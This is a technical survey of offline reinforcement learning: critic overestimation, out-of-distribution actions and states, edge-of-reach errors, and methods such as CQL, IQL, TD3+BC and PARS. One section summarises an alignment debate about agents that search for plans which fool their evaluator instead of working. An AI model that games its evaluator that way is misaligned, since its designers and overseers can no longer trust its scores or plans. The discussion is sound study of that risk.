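θ ← θ + α ∇θπ(s) ∇ₐQ(s, a), with a = π(s)

where θ stands for the actor's parameters and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₐQ is the direction in which a change of action raises the estimate fastest, and ∇θπ translates this into a change of parameters. The update depends on the critic's slope and not on its height, so a critic can have nearly correct values and still send the actor the wrong way.

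Suppose the true value of action a is 1 − a², so the best action is 0, and the critic's estimate is 1 − a² + 0.4a. At a = 0 the true slope is zero, so the error alone determines where the actor moves next. If the actor simply outputs a and the step size α is 0.1, the action moves from 0 to 0.04, then to 0.072, and settles at 0.2. The estimate there is 1.04 and the true value is 0.96. With an error of −0.4a, the actor would settle at −0.2, where the estimate and true value are the same as before. If both errors are equally likely, the critic is unbiased at every fixed action, but it always overestimates the value of the action the actor settles on by 0.08. If each dimension of the action has an error like this, the overestimates add up, reaching 0.64 for a robot with eight motors.

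The actor moves further where the true value is flatter. If the true value were 1 − 0.1a², the same error would move the actor to a = 1, the upper end of an action range from −1 to 1. The true value of the chosen action would fall by only 0.1, but its estimated value would be 1.3 instead of 0.9. That error of 0.4 would enter the training target of every transition leading to this state.

The actor also improves by climbing the critic, so avoiding this altogether gives up some of that improvement. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* compares climbing, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, to weighted cloning, which copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. Climbing did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated cheetah, with values from offline Sarsa, climbing scored 131 and weighted cloning scored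 78. A third method, which sampled several actions from an imitation of the behaviour policy and took the one with the highest estimate, scored 89. The critic's slopes thus contained useful information that reweighting the recorded actions did not extract, at least while the penalty kept the actor near the data.

### The edge of the action range

Without such a penalty, the actor can move beyond the actions in the data. Suppose the true value is 1 − 4(a − 0.6)², the allowed actions run from 0 to 1, and the data cover only actions up to 0.5. At 0.5, the true value is 0.96 and its slope is 0.8. Suppose also that the critic is exact on the data and continues in a straight line beyond them. Because that line keeps rising, the actor moves all the way to a = 1, where the critic's estimate is 1.36 but the true value is 0.36.

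ReLU networks tend to extrapolate linearly outside their training data, so *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* treats unseen actions outside the convex hull of the recorded actions as a greater danger than unseen actions inside it. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the recorded actions. If the log for a state contains the actions −0.5 and 0.5, then 0.1 lies inside the hull and 0.8 lies outside it.

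Actions inside the hull are not always safe, though. If −0.5 steers a robot past an obstacle on the left and 0.5 steers it past on the right, their average drives it into the obstacle, and a critic that interpolates will rate this average highly. Unlike extrapolation, interpolation limits how high the estimate can go. With many action dimensions, the hull also contains only a small part of the allowed range. If the recorded actions span the middle 80% of the range in each of eight dimensions, the hull covers at most 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the allowed actions. An upward trend in the critic's estimate along any one dimension is enough to draw the policy outside the hull.

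The drift to the boundary that the paper measured appeared on all four datasets it reports. On data from the hopping robot, value-maximising actions lay at 0.95 of the largest possible distance from the centre, against 0.62 for the recorded ones. On a robot-hand task and two mazes, the figures were 0.98 to 0.99 against 0.81 to 0.84. (Choosing every coordinate at random would give a little under 0.6.)

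The critic in this test learned by offline Sarsa, which avoids the feedback in which overrated actions raise their own targets. Maximising over a finished critic is therefore enough to cause the drift. Actions far from the centre are not always errors, since some control problems call for full force. The test measured where the policy would go, but not how much reward it would lose there.

Yue and colleagues observed the same drift in networks whose targets used the highest-rated action, with no penalty on unfamiliar actions and no target network. The greedy actions always moved to the border of the allowed range before they stopped changing, as the theory of self-excitation assumes. Straight-line extrapolation partly explains why they settle there, because an action at the border stays the best until the slope there changes sign.

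A small regression experiment in the 2025 paper shows why it is hard to say what a critic should predict outside its data. The network was trained to predict the distance of points in a square from the centre, using only points at distances up to 0.5. An ordinary network's predictions rose steeply outside this circle. With layer normalisation they rose less, but were still higher than inside it. The paper calls both results overestimation, but the true distance also keeps rising outside the circle, so a rising prediction is not necessarily wrong, and the training data cannot settle whether it is. The paper still penalises actions outside the feasible range to push the estimates down, arguing that an offline policy should then prefer the best action supported by its data.

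### Unfamiliar states at deployment

The critic evaluates states as well as actions. In model-free offline training, which uses the logged transitions directly, the states are nearly always from the dataset. Each critic update uses a logged state and the logged state that follows it, and the actor trains only on logged states. States unlike those in the dataset appear mainly once the policy is in use.

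*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a policy can reach states outside its training data. The policy may take an unfamiliar action that leads to one. The environment may be random, so that even a recorded action leads somewhere new, or the episode may start in a state missing from the data. Wind or a person may also push a robot off course. Since the policy has had no training in such a state, its action there is arbitrary and can carry it further from the data.

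One experiment measured the values of states reached by policies trained with conservative Q-learning and TD3+BC on Halfcheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The values came from another agent trained online until it converged. Both offline policies tended to end up in states outside the dataset with extremely low values. This is evidence of bad outcomes in unfamiliar states, but it doesn't show that a critic had overrated those states and drawn the policy there. In model-free training, overestimates of unfamiliar actions in familiar states draw the policy toward those actions, which then lead to unfamiliar states.

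*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* found that policies that struggled in new states were often close to optimal in logged ones. Data with wider coverage helped, even when the recorded behaviour was worse. Adjusting the policy during deployment, by following the critic in the states the agent reached, also helped. This adjustment would have failed if the critic's estimates were mostly wrong in those states, so on these tasks the critic generalised to new states better than the policy did.

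### States at the edge of reach

Model-based methods introduce unfamiliar states during training. They learn a model of the environment from the log and then train the agent in it. The agent can try any action there and get a simulated outcome, which seems to solve the problem of actions missing from the log. Because the model's errors build up over a long simulation, these methods usually start each simulation from a logged state and stop it after k steps. In the experiments below, k was 1 or 5, although an episode on these tasks can last 1,000 steps.

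*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that stopping simulated rollouts early, after k steps, leaves errors in the values of some states uncorrected. A state is "edge-of-reach" if some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it sooner. Such a state appears in the simulated data only as a next state, never as one from which the agent acts, so its value enters training targets but no update corrects it.

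Suppose an agent in a corridor of numbered cells moves at most one cell per step and all rewards are 0. The log covers cells 0 to 10, and k is 5. From cell 10, the agent can get to cell 14 in four steps and act from there, but it reaches cell 15 only when the simulation ends. If the table's entries for cell 15 start at 2 and all others start at 0, with γ = 0.99, the move from 14 to 15 gets a value of 1.98. The best move in cell 10 gets about 1.90, and the best move in cell 0 gets about 1.72. The agent learns to head for cell 15 from everywhere, although every simulated transition was correct. Raising k to 6 would fix cell 15 but leave the same problem at cell 16.

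In a table this error stays at 2. With shared parameters it can grow, as it did in the three-cell column without s₃.

If this is the main problem, a better model should not solve it. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself, which removed all model error. Existing methods subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. With a perfect model the penalty is zero, so they all become the same algorithm. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, with their own method, RAVL, which uses the lowest estimate from a group of critics. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

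| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
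| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

On five of the nine datasets, the policy failed when it was trained with a perfect model. The abstract's statement that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong, since Halfcheetah was hardly affected on two datasets and Hopper kept most of its score on one. Because the model was perfect, model errors cannot explain any of the losses. The uncertainty penalty must also have been suppressing another problem, which appeared once the penalty was removed.

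The rewards in the learned models were also far too small to explain the value estimates. Without a penalty, the estimates passed 10¹⁰, which at γ = 0.99 would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step. The average reward in the model was 4.89 on one Halfcheetah dataset, against 5.01 in the real simulator, and the figures for the other two robots were just as close. The excess therefore had to come from bootstrapping.

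A smaller experiment isolates the cause. The agent moved around a plane, with a perfect model, 10-step simulations, and 30-step episodes. Its returns rose for the first 25 rounds of training. Then the policy began to move toward places it had not yet visited, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, where training could not correct the value estimates. Eventually it ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge. Sims and colleagues then repeated the training with correct values inserted only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states used, and the agent learned the task.

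Selection made the effect of missing data worse. The policy moved toward states with high estimated values, so it sampled the 0.4% of states with errors more often, which spread those errors to the rest of the value function. If the policy had moved at random, errors in so few states might have done little harm.

Sims and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties had worked mainly by accident, because a model tends to be uncertain about the same distant states whose values go uncorrected. On three datasets, the correlation between one such penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics was modest, at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27, so the two measures overlap only partly. The perfect-model test supports their argument much more strongly.

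### Longer simulations

Longer simulations reduce the influence of edge states. The updates along a simulation of H steps add up to an H-step return, in which the final value estimate has weight γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) made long simulations workable. They trained 100 models and ended a simulation only when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the dataset. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the simulations lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The method did not penalize uncertainty, but it was competitive with leading methods that do.

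Shortening the simulations by lowering the disagreement cutoff brought the overestimation back. With the cutoff at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, scores dropped to 5 or less on 16 datasets, and the estimated values far exceeded what the policies earned. The average score over 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. It was 45.1 with the cutoff at the 99th percentile and 69.6 at the 99.9th.

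This agrees with Sims and colleagues' account, although the cutoff changes which states the agent practises in as well as the bootstrapped estimate. Long simulations alone were not always enough. On one Hopper dataset, adding a penalty for model uncertainty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The approach also needs a model that remains accurate enough to be useful over hundreds of steps. In robot mazes, where contact with the ground and walls makes good models difficult to learn, the method averaged 28.8, while the best model-based competitor reached 64.9.

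### When the attraction is useful

An online agent's attraction to overrated places helps it explore, and Sutton and Barto describe methods that create this attraction on purpose by starting every estimate too high. Suppose ten actions give rewards between 0 and 1, all estimates start at 5, and the step size is 0.1. Any action the agent tries drops below 4.7, so it tries all ten before repeating one, without choosing at random. If the agent learned from a fixed log instead, any action missing from the data would stay at 5 because the agent could not try it.

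The agent in Sims and colleagues' plane fell between these two cases. It could collect unlimited simulated data, and its attraction to unvisited places led it to exactly the states where its estimates were wrong, but the simulation always ended before it could act there. Sims and colleagues suggest studying whether the same effect influences exploration in online learning, where programs also cut simulations short.

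An agent can also explore sensibly without overrating anything. In an example from Ni and colleagues with two slot machines, the log covers only the first machine, which pays out half the time, and the agent will get 100 plays. Their models agree about the first machine but disagree about the second, where the uncertainty is about ten times as high. A large enough penalty for uncertainty makes the agent play the first machine every time. Without the penalty, an agent that remembers its results learns to try the second machine for a while and then commit to the better one.

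Suppose the agent tries the second machine ten times and then chooses correctly. If that machine pays out 10% of the time, the agent loses 4 of an expected 50 payouts. If it pays out 90% of the time, the agent gains 40. It is worth trying the unknown machine because the agent can learn and switch back, not because its estimate is inflated. This only works if the agent can change its behaviour after deployment and can tolerate some bad plays, so a policy that must commit to one machine in advance doesn't benefit.

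### Agents that exploit their own evaluator

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have discussed the same selection effect in more capable systems. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alex Turner (2022) considers an agent that searches for the plan an evaluator scores highest. The evaluator might be a model of human judgement or a formula that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce. An agent motivated only by the score has no reason to prefer a plan that works over one that fools the evaluator, and the one that fools the evaluator often scores higher. Turner argues that no evaluator will be robust against a search over all possible plans, so designers should not build agents motivated by high evaluations.

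The strength of this argument depends on how the errors are distributed. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. If their scores had independent normal errors, the largest error would average about 9.3 standard deviations, only six times the figure for ten plans. That might be tolerable if good plans differed from bad ones by much more. The argument is far stronger if the evaluator fails completely on a few plans, because their scores can be almost arbitrarily high and a thorough search will find such a plan however rare it is. Learned critics provide some evidence for this second case, since their errors on unfamiliar actions grow with distance from the data and can exceed every true value.

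In the replies, Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, objected that an AI that does not search for the best plan may lose to a competitor that does. Turner answered that searching everything is wasteful, because the agent must then defend its evaluator against the plans it generates. He said a sensible agent would consider a few plans, as people do, and avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it. Wei Dai replied that choosing among the remaining plans is still a search, and that people fall for scams and invent destructive ideologies even with limited searching. He added that an AI as capable as a whole society would have to search about as much as a society does. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed, but held that an agent that cares about the outcome, unlike one that cares about the score, has a reason to avoid its own errors.

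Considering fewer plans weakens the optimiser's curse but does not remove it. In the simplest case, comparing three plans instead of ten lowers the expected disappointment from 1.54 to 0.85 standard deviations. If the three plans come from a learned process that was trained to produce high-scoring plans, most of the selection has already happened before the agent compares them.

Another commenter suggested replacing the maximum with a softmax, arguing that maximising over uncertain estimates just selects noise. This helps with ordinary noise. If ten actions are all worth 0, their estimates have errors of standard deviation 1, and the softmax picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), the chosen action's estimate averages roughly half the 1.54 that a maximum would give. But Wei Dai pointed out that a softmax behaves like a maximum when one option's estimate is far above the rest.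 If one action is overrated by 10 and the other nine estimates are correct, the softmax picks the overrated action more than 99.9% of the time.

Wei Dai also proposed an evaluator that could refuse to score a plan it could not safely assess. Turner replied that the refusal mechanism would need to be perfectly robust too. A milder version of this problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, where a method that detects unfamiliar actions can make mistakes and training can then move the policy toward them. RAVL's results suggest that an imperfect detector can still be good enough when the policy controls a simulated robot and changes by small gradient steps. The results are weak evidence about an agent that can reason about how the detector works.

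Turner's argument is about what a trained agent wants, but the experiments show that an actor network can exploit its critic without any motive to deceive it and without an exhaustive search. Gradient steps toward higher estimates were enough. The damage also depended on feedback, which the agent never gets at the edge of a simulation. Similarly, limiting the damage from errors in an evaluator of plans depends on whether someone can check the results of a bad plan and correct the evaluator in time.

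## Offline methods that restrict or penalise unseen actions

An actor-critic method uses its learned policy π in two places. The critic's training target is r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), and the actor's objective is to maximise Q(s, π(s)). An overrated action does damage through both. The main offline methods change one or both of these expressions:

| Method | Change to the critic's training | Change to the policy |
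|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | the next action must resemble recorded ones | picks from the same restricted set |
| TD3+BC | none | pays a penalty for distance from recorded actions |
| Conservative Q-learning | an extra term lowers the values of actions the policy favours | none |
| Implicit Q-learning | a value learned from recorded actions replaces Q(s′, π(s′)) | copies recorded actions, the better ones more |
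| Critic ensembles | the lowest of several estimates replaces Q | maximises the lowest estimate |

These methods all favour the behaviour in the log, without adding information about what an unseen action would do. How strongly they should favour it depends on how good that behaviour was.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning in 2019, alongside their hopping-robot experiments. When Q-values are stored in a table, the method computes the maximum in the target only over actions that were recorded in the next state. In the three-cell column example, the log of one straight walk contains only one action in s₂, so no target uses the incorrect value of 2 for moving up, and Q(s₁, down) converges to the correct value of 0.81.

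In a deterministic environment, the tabular method provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. The proof requires every recorded next state to have at least one recorded action, unless the episode ended there. Complete trajectories meet this condition, but a random sample of transitions may not.

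With continuous states, the exact next state rarely occurs twice, so the deep version, BCQ, looks for actions that resemble recorded ones. It computes each target in five steps:

1. A generative model, trained on the log, produces n actions typical of the next state s′.
2. A second network shifts each action by at most Φ toward a higher estimated value.
3. Two critics rate each shifted action.
4. BCQ combines the two ratings into a weighted average that favours the lower one.
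5. The best combined rating, multiplied by γ and added to the reward, becomes the target for both critics.

Suppose the lower rating has a weight of 0.75. An action rated 6 and 10 then scores 7.0, while one rated 7 and 7.5 scores about 7.1. The second action scores higher despite its lower average because the critics' ratings of it are closer together. When the agent acts, it generates and shifts candidate actions in the same way and takes the one with the highest estimate.

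With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ copies the data, and with a large n and Φ it approaches ordinary Q-learning. A large n weakens the restriction even when Φ is 0. If 1% of the generated actions are unlike the data and overrated, the chance that at least one of them appears is about 10% with 10 candidates and 63% with 100, and the maximum then selects it.

In the 2019 experiments, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data on every task, using the same settings throughout. One dataset came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions, and BCQ performed much better than this expert. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on expert data without noise or random actions.

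### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the generative model. They started from TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with two critics, and kept its target, which *SelfBC* (2024) writes out as

r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

where a′ is the actor's action plus a little random noise. They changed only the actor's objective, which becomes the average over the log of

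cQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and c sets how much the critic's opinion counts. They also rescaled every state feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The result matched the leading methods of 2021 in less than half the running time.

The choice of c is hard, as an earlier example shows. The true value of an action is 1 − 4(a − 0.6)², and the critic is exact up to a = 0.5, where the data end, and continues in a straight line from there. If the recorded actions average 0.4, the actor settles at these points:

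| c | Action chosen | Critic's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure imitation) | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.36 | 0.36 |

With a moderate c, the policy finds the best action, which lies outside the data. With a larger c, it does worse than imitation, while the critic's estimate keeps rising. No one could tell from the log which row applied. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes the remaining task as finding a weight that stops overestimation from spreading but still lets the policy improve on the data.

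The right c also depends on the size of the rewards, so TD3+BC divides Q by its average absolute value in the batch, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains. The same c can then be used on more datasets, but the best c still depends on the quality of the recorded actions.

A squared-distance penalty is also lowest at the average of the recorded actions. In the earlier obstacle example, where −0.5 and 0.5 are equally common in the log, that average is 0, the action that causes the crash.

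### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) puts no restriction on the actor and instead lowers the critic's estimates for the actions the actor prefers. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to minimise

α × (average Q of actions drawn from μ − average Q of recorded actions) + ½ × average (Q(s, a) − target)²

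where μ is a distribution over actions, in the main theorem the current policy, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α [μ(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1]

where π_b is the behaviour policy. The formula lowers an action's value if the policy takes it more often than the data did, and raises it if the policy takes it less often.

Suppose a state has two actions, both with a true value of 1. The data contain the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%, the policy picks each half the time, and α is 0.1. The estimates are then 1.04 and 0.60, and their average under the policy is 0.82. This average is below the true value, as the theorem guarantees. The first action's estimate is above its true value because the theorem bounds only the policy's average value in each recorded state, not the value of each action. Dropping the loss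 term for recorded actions gives a bound on every action's value, but it lowers the estimates further.

The theorem has two conditions that matter in practice. First, α must be large enough to outweigh the errors from finite data. The required α grows as the policy approaches the behaviour policy, because the two averages in the penalty nearly cancel. If the policy in the example picked the first action 85% of the time instead of 50%, α would have to be 64 times as large. Second, every action must appear in the data. A missing action has no squared error to counteract the penalty, so its estimate in the table falls without limit.

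A lower bound can also be far too low. If the same state repeats forever with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, its true value is 100. The estimate is 82 with α = 0.1 and −78 with α = 1, and both satisfy the theorem.

In practice, CQL chooses μ to favour highly rated actions while staying spread out, which turns the penalty into

α × average of [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

This form lowers each action's value in proportion to the action's softmax probability, so an action valued far above the rest receives almost all of the reduction. For continuous actions, the algorithm has to estimate the sum from samples, which Fujimoto and Gu identify as the part of CQL that takes the most computation.

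Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that CQL often reached two to five times the return of earlier methods. A year later, Fujimoto and Gu removed the changes in CQL's code other than the penalty, such as an initial phase of pure imitation, and performance fell sharply on many tasks, so part of the gain depended on those changes.

The penalty also raises the estimated values of recorded actions, whether they were good or bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the share of random data grew. Some of that decline would occur with any method, because there were fewer expert examples.

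### Does the penalty make the critic too steep?

Choi and Xu (2026) argue in *RankQ* that CQL's penalty has no lower limit, so long offline training can push the values of unseen actions very far below those of recorded ones. The actor follows the critic's slope, which becomes very steep when neighbouring actions differ hugely in value. This is consistent with their measurements on a simulated cube-stacking robot, where CQL's slopes showed the largest spikes during offline training. The spikes were smaller with Cal-QL, a variant that stops pushing an estimate down once it falls to the value of a reference policy.

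The argument best fits the plain form of the penalty, which pushes an action's estimated value down with constant strength as long as the policy keeps choosing that action. In the log-sum-exp form with a finite set of actions, the push weakens as the action's estimated value falls. The gap still grows without limit, but in the tabular case it grows only logarithmically with the number of updates.

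Their own method, RankQ, replaces the penalty with comparisons. It requires a recorded action from a successful attempt to have a higher value than four alternatives: the same action with some noise, the same action with twice the noise, a random action, and an action recorded in an unrelated state. It also ranks less noisy actions above noisier ones, and recorded actions from failed attempts above random ones. Each comparison adds

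log(1 + exp(Q(worse) − Q(better)))

to the critic's loss. The push is 0.5 when the two values are equal and below 0.01 once the better action leads by 5.

Choi and Xu tested RankQ on a pretrained vision-language-action model, a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. For each simulated task, the data were 200 of the model's own attempts. The success rates after offline training, in per cent and averaged over three runs, were:

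| Task | Before training | CQL | Cal-QL | RankQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot onto plate | 73.5 | 74.3 | 33.0 | 89.7 |
| Cube stacking | 24.0 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 70.7 |
| Spoon into bowl | 20.5 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 47.8 |

About 80% of the attempts at the two harder tasks failed, so a method that favours all recorded actions mostly favours bad ones. Unlike the penalty in CQL, RankQ uses information about which attempts succeeded. The order reversed on a standard task in which a robot hand turns a pen, where RankQ succeeded 5% of the time after offline training, compared with 53% for CQL and 75% for Cal-QL. After further training online, RankQ almost caught up with Cal-QL.

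A control experiment suggests that steep slopes were not the main cause of CQL's failure on cube stacking. A version of CQL with the same smooth, fading loss stayed near the model's initial success rate, and so did a version that used only successful attempts. The difference in performance came from the comparisons themselves, especially those with actions from unrelated states, and performance collapsed when those were removed.

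RankQ's advantage shrank with more simulated data and online training. In a test on a real robot with 72 arrangements of cubes, the original model succeeded 31 times, Cal-QL 61, an early version of the RankQ policy 64 and the final version 61. RankQ also relies on the assumption that actions closer to a successful one are better on average, which fails when a small change in steering leads into an obstacle.

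### Following the log for several steps

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep CQL's penalty but change the target. They compute it backwards along a recorded trajectory:

Gᵢ = rᵢ + γ [(1 − λ) Q(sᵢ₊₁, π(sᵢ₊₁)) + λGᵢ₊₁]

At each step, the recorded continuation has weight λ and the learned policy's action has weight 1 − λ. Without the penalty, the estimates converge to the value of a mixed policy that acts like the data with probability λ and like the learned policy otherwise.

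This reduces the build-up of small errors, so the critic needs less of a penalty. If the policy's next action is overrated by b at every backup, one-step targets accumulate an error of 99b at γ = 0.99. With λ = 0.7, the overrated action supplies only 30% of the next value, and the error is about 30b on long trajectories, or about 36b with the five-step segments Kim and Oh used.

The method's total score on 15 locomotion datasets was 1,252, compared with 1,010 for CQL, and its total on six robot mazes was 398, compared with 304. It was also less sensitive to α on a walking robot. Training with other multi-step targets was faster for the first 200,000 updates, but performance then got worse.

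Kim and Oh prove that the mixed policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy if the penalty is large enough to cover sampling error. The guarantee does not extend to the learned actor on its own. The drawback is that the critic's estimates assume the agent will partly repeat the recorded behaviour. Kim and Oh warn that one-step targets can be better on poor data, although their method beat CQL on all three datasets of random actions.

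### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never asks the critic about an unseen action during training. It learns a separate state value V(s) from the Q-values of recorded actions, using an asymmetric squared error called the expectile loss:

|τ − 1{x < 0}| x², with x = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here 1{x < 0} is 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action whose value is above V(s) has nine times the weight of one whose value is below it, so V(s) settles near the top of the recorded values.

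Suppose a state has two recorded actions with values 1 and 0, and the better one makes up a share p of the data. Its upward pull on V is proportional to τp(1 − V), and the other action's downward pull to (1 − τ)(1 − p)V. Setting them equal gives

V = τp / [τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)]

| τ | V if the better action is half the data | V if it is a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
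| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

As τ approaches 1, V approaches the maximum over the recorded actions. A third action missing from the log could have an estimate of 50 without affecting V.

*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists the two remaining parts of the algorithm. The critic learns Q by ordinary squared error toward r + γV(s′). The policy then learns to imitate each recorded action with weight exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). With β = 3, an action with Q = 1 gets about 20 times the weight of an action with Q = 0 in the same state. If a tenth of the recorded actions in that state have Q = 1 and the rest have Q = 0, 69% of the policy's choices there have Q = 1.

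Raising τ captures more of the value of rare good actions, but it also makes V more sensitive to the critic's errors. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as a typical value, at which V captures only a fifth of the benefit of an action found in a tenth of the data. At 0.99 it captures nearly all of it. If all the actions are worth 0 and the critic overrates a tenth of them by 1, V absorbs the error in the same proportions. IQL removes extrapolation from the targets, but with a high τ it keeps much of the maximisation bias among recorded actions.

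The separate Q-function is important when outcomes are random. If an action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, Q learns its average, 0.5, and V takes an expectile of these averages across actions. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training a humanoid robot, instead fits V directly to multi-step returns with an expectile loss. With τ = 0.9, this would value the same random payoff at 0.9, because the loss gives more weight to lucky outcomes. ROVE still raised success rates on both of its tasks over three rounds of training, from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. Each round added new attempts and human corrections, so the gains did not come from a fixed log alone.

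### Ensembles and pessimistic value iteration

Pessimistic value iteration lowers each estimate according to how little data supports it:

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − u(s, a)

with r and V(s′) averaged over the data. In a table, the penalty u can be proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the pair appears. With a factor of 1, an action that averages 0.6 over 400 trials scores 0.55, and one that averages 0.9 over four trials scores 0.4. The method picks the first. If the penalty exceeds the true error everywhere, the estimates are lower bounds. The cost is that a good action with few trials loses to a mediocre one with many.

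Neural networks have no such counts, because nearly every state is new. The usual substitute is to train N critics from different random starting weights and use the lowest estimate. The critics' estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce.

The one-weight critic Q(a) = wa, trained only on a = 0.5 with no rewards, shows how taking the minimum over several critics can stop divergence. With a single critic, any positive w grows. With several, if at least one weight is negative, the highest minimum is 0, at a = 0, so the target is 0 and every weight shrinks. If each weight is independently equally likely to start positive or negative, all of them are positive a quarter of the time with two critics, but only once in 1,024 with ten. When all the weights are positive, every critic overestimates the unseen actions' values, which diverge as before.

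Using the lowest critic's estimate introduces a downward bias, the mirror image of maximisation bias, but adding critics increases this pessimism slowly. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean with ten critics, and only 3.04 below with 500. This helps explain why some datasets need so many critics, up to 500 when a method relies on an ensemble alone, according to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*.

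Zhang and colleagues (2026), who propose a pessimistic auxiliary policy, use only two critics. They subtract β times half the difference between the two estimates from their average. With β = 1, the value they use, this equals the lower of the two estimates (for estimates of 3 and 5, 4 − 1 = 3). Their new step is to move the policy's action a limited distance in the direction that increases this lower estimate before computing a target. They shrink the distance to zero during training. The step avoids actions on which the critics disagree, but if both critics' estimates rise together beyond the data, it moves the action further from the data.

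### Penalties outside the allowed range

Penalising unseen actions can also lower the value estimates of nearby recorded actions. PARS, the algorithm in the 2025 paper on infeasible actions, avoids most of this effect by penalising actions that the robot cannot perform. It samples actions 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed limits and trains the critic to give them the lowest possible return.

In the TD3+BC example, the critic's estimate rose from 0.96 at a = 0.5 to 1.36 at a = 1. If the critic also had to output 0 at a = 100 and was linear between a = 0.5 and a = 100, its estimate at a = 1 would be about 0.955. The estimate would then fall slightly across the allowed range instead of rising, so it would no longer push the actor away from the data. Penalties placed closer to the allowed range lowered performance.

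PARS also multiplies all rewards by a constant and uses layer normalisation. Larger targets force the network to distinguish more finely between inputs, so raising the value of a recorded action spills over less onto distant ones. Without normalisation, larger rewards did not have this benefit. The rest of PARS is TD3+BC with 4 or 10 critics. The paper compares average scores in three groups of tasks:

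| Method | Robot mazes (8 datasets) | Robot hand (8) | Locomotion (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 20.5 | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| CQL | 40.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| IQL | 50.7 | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| SAC-N (lowest of N critics) | 0.0 | 22.0 | 76.3 |
| ReBRAC (a successor of TD3+BC) | 60.6 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| PARS | 81.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

The three older methods score nearly the same on locomotion but very differently in the mazes, so a ranking on one group of tasks is a poor guide to the ranking on another. The ensemble is the clearest example, as it did very well on locomotion but never solved a maze. On the two datasets from the largest maze, PARS scored 66 and 51, and no other method in this comparison exceeded 23.

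However, PARS needs tuning. Its results come from searching about ten combinations of settings, although one combination also worked well across the mazes. On a benchmark, it is easy to choose settings by testing them in a simulator, but someone with only logged data cannot do this.

### Flow-based policies

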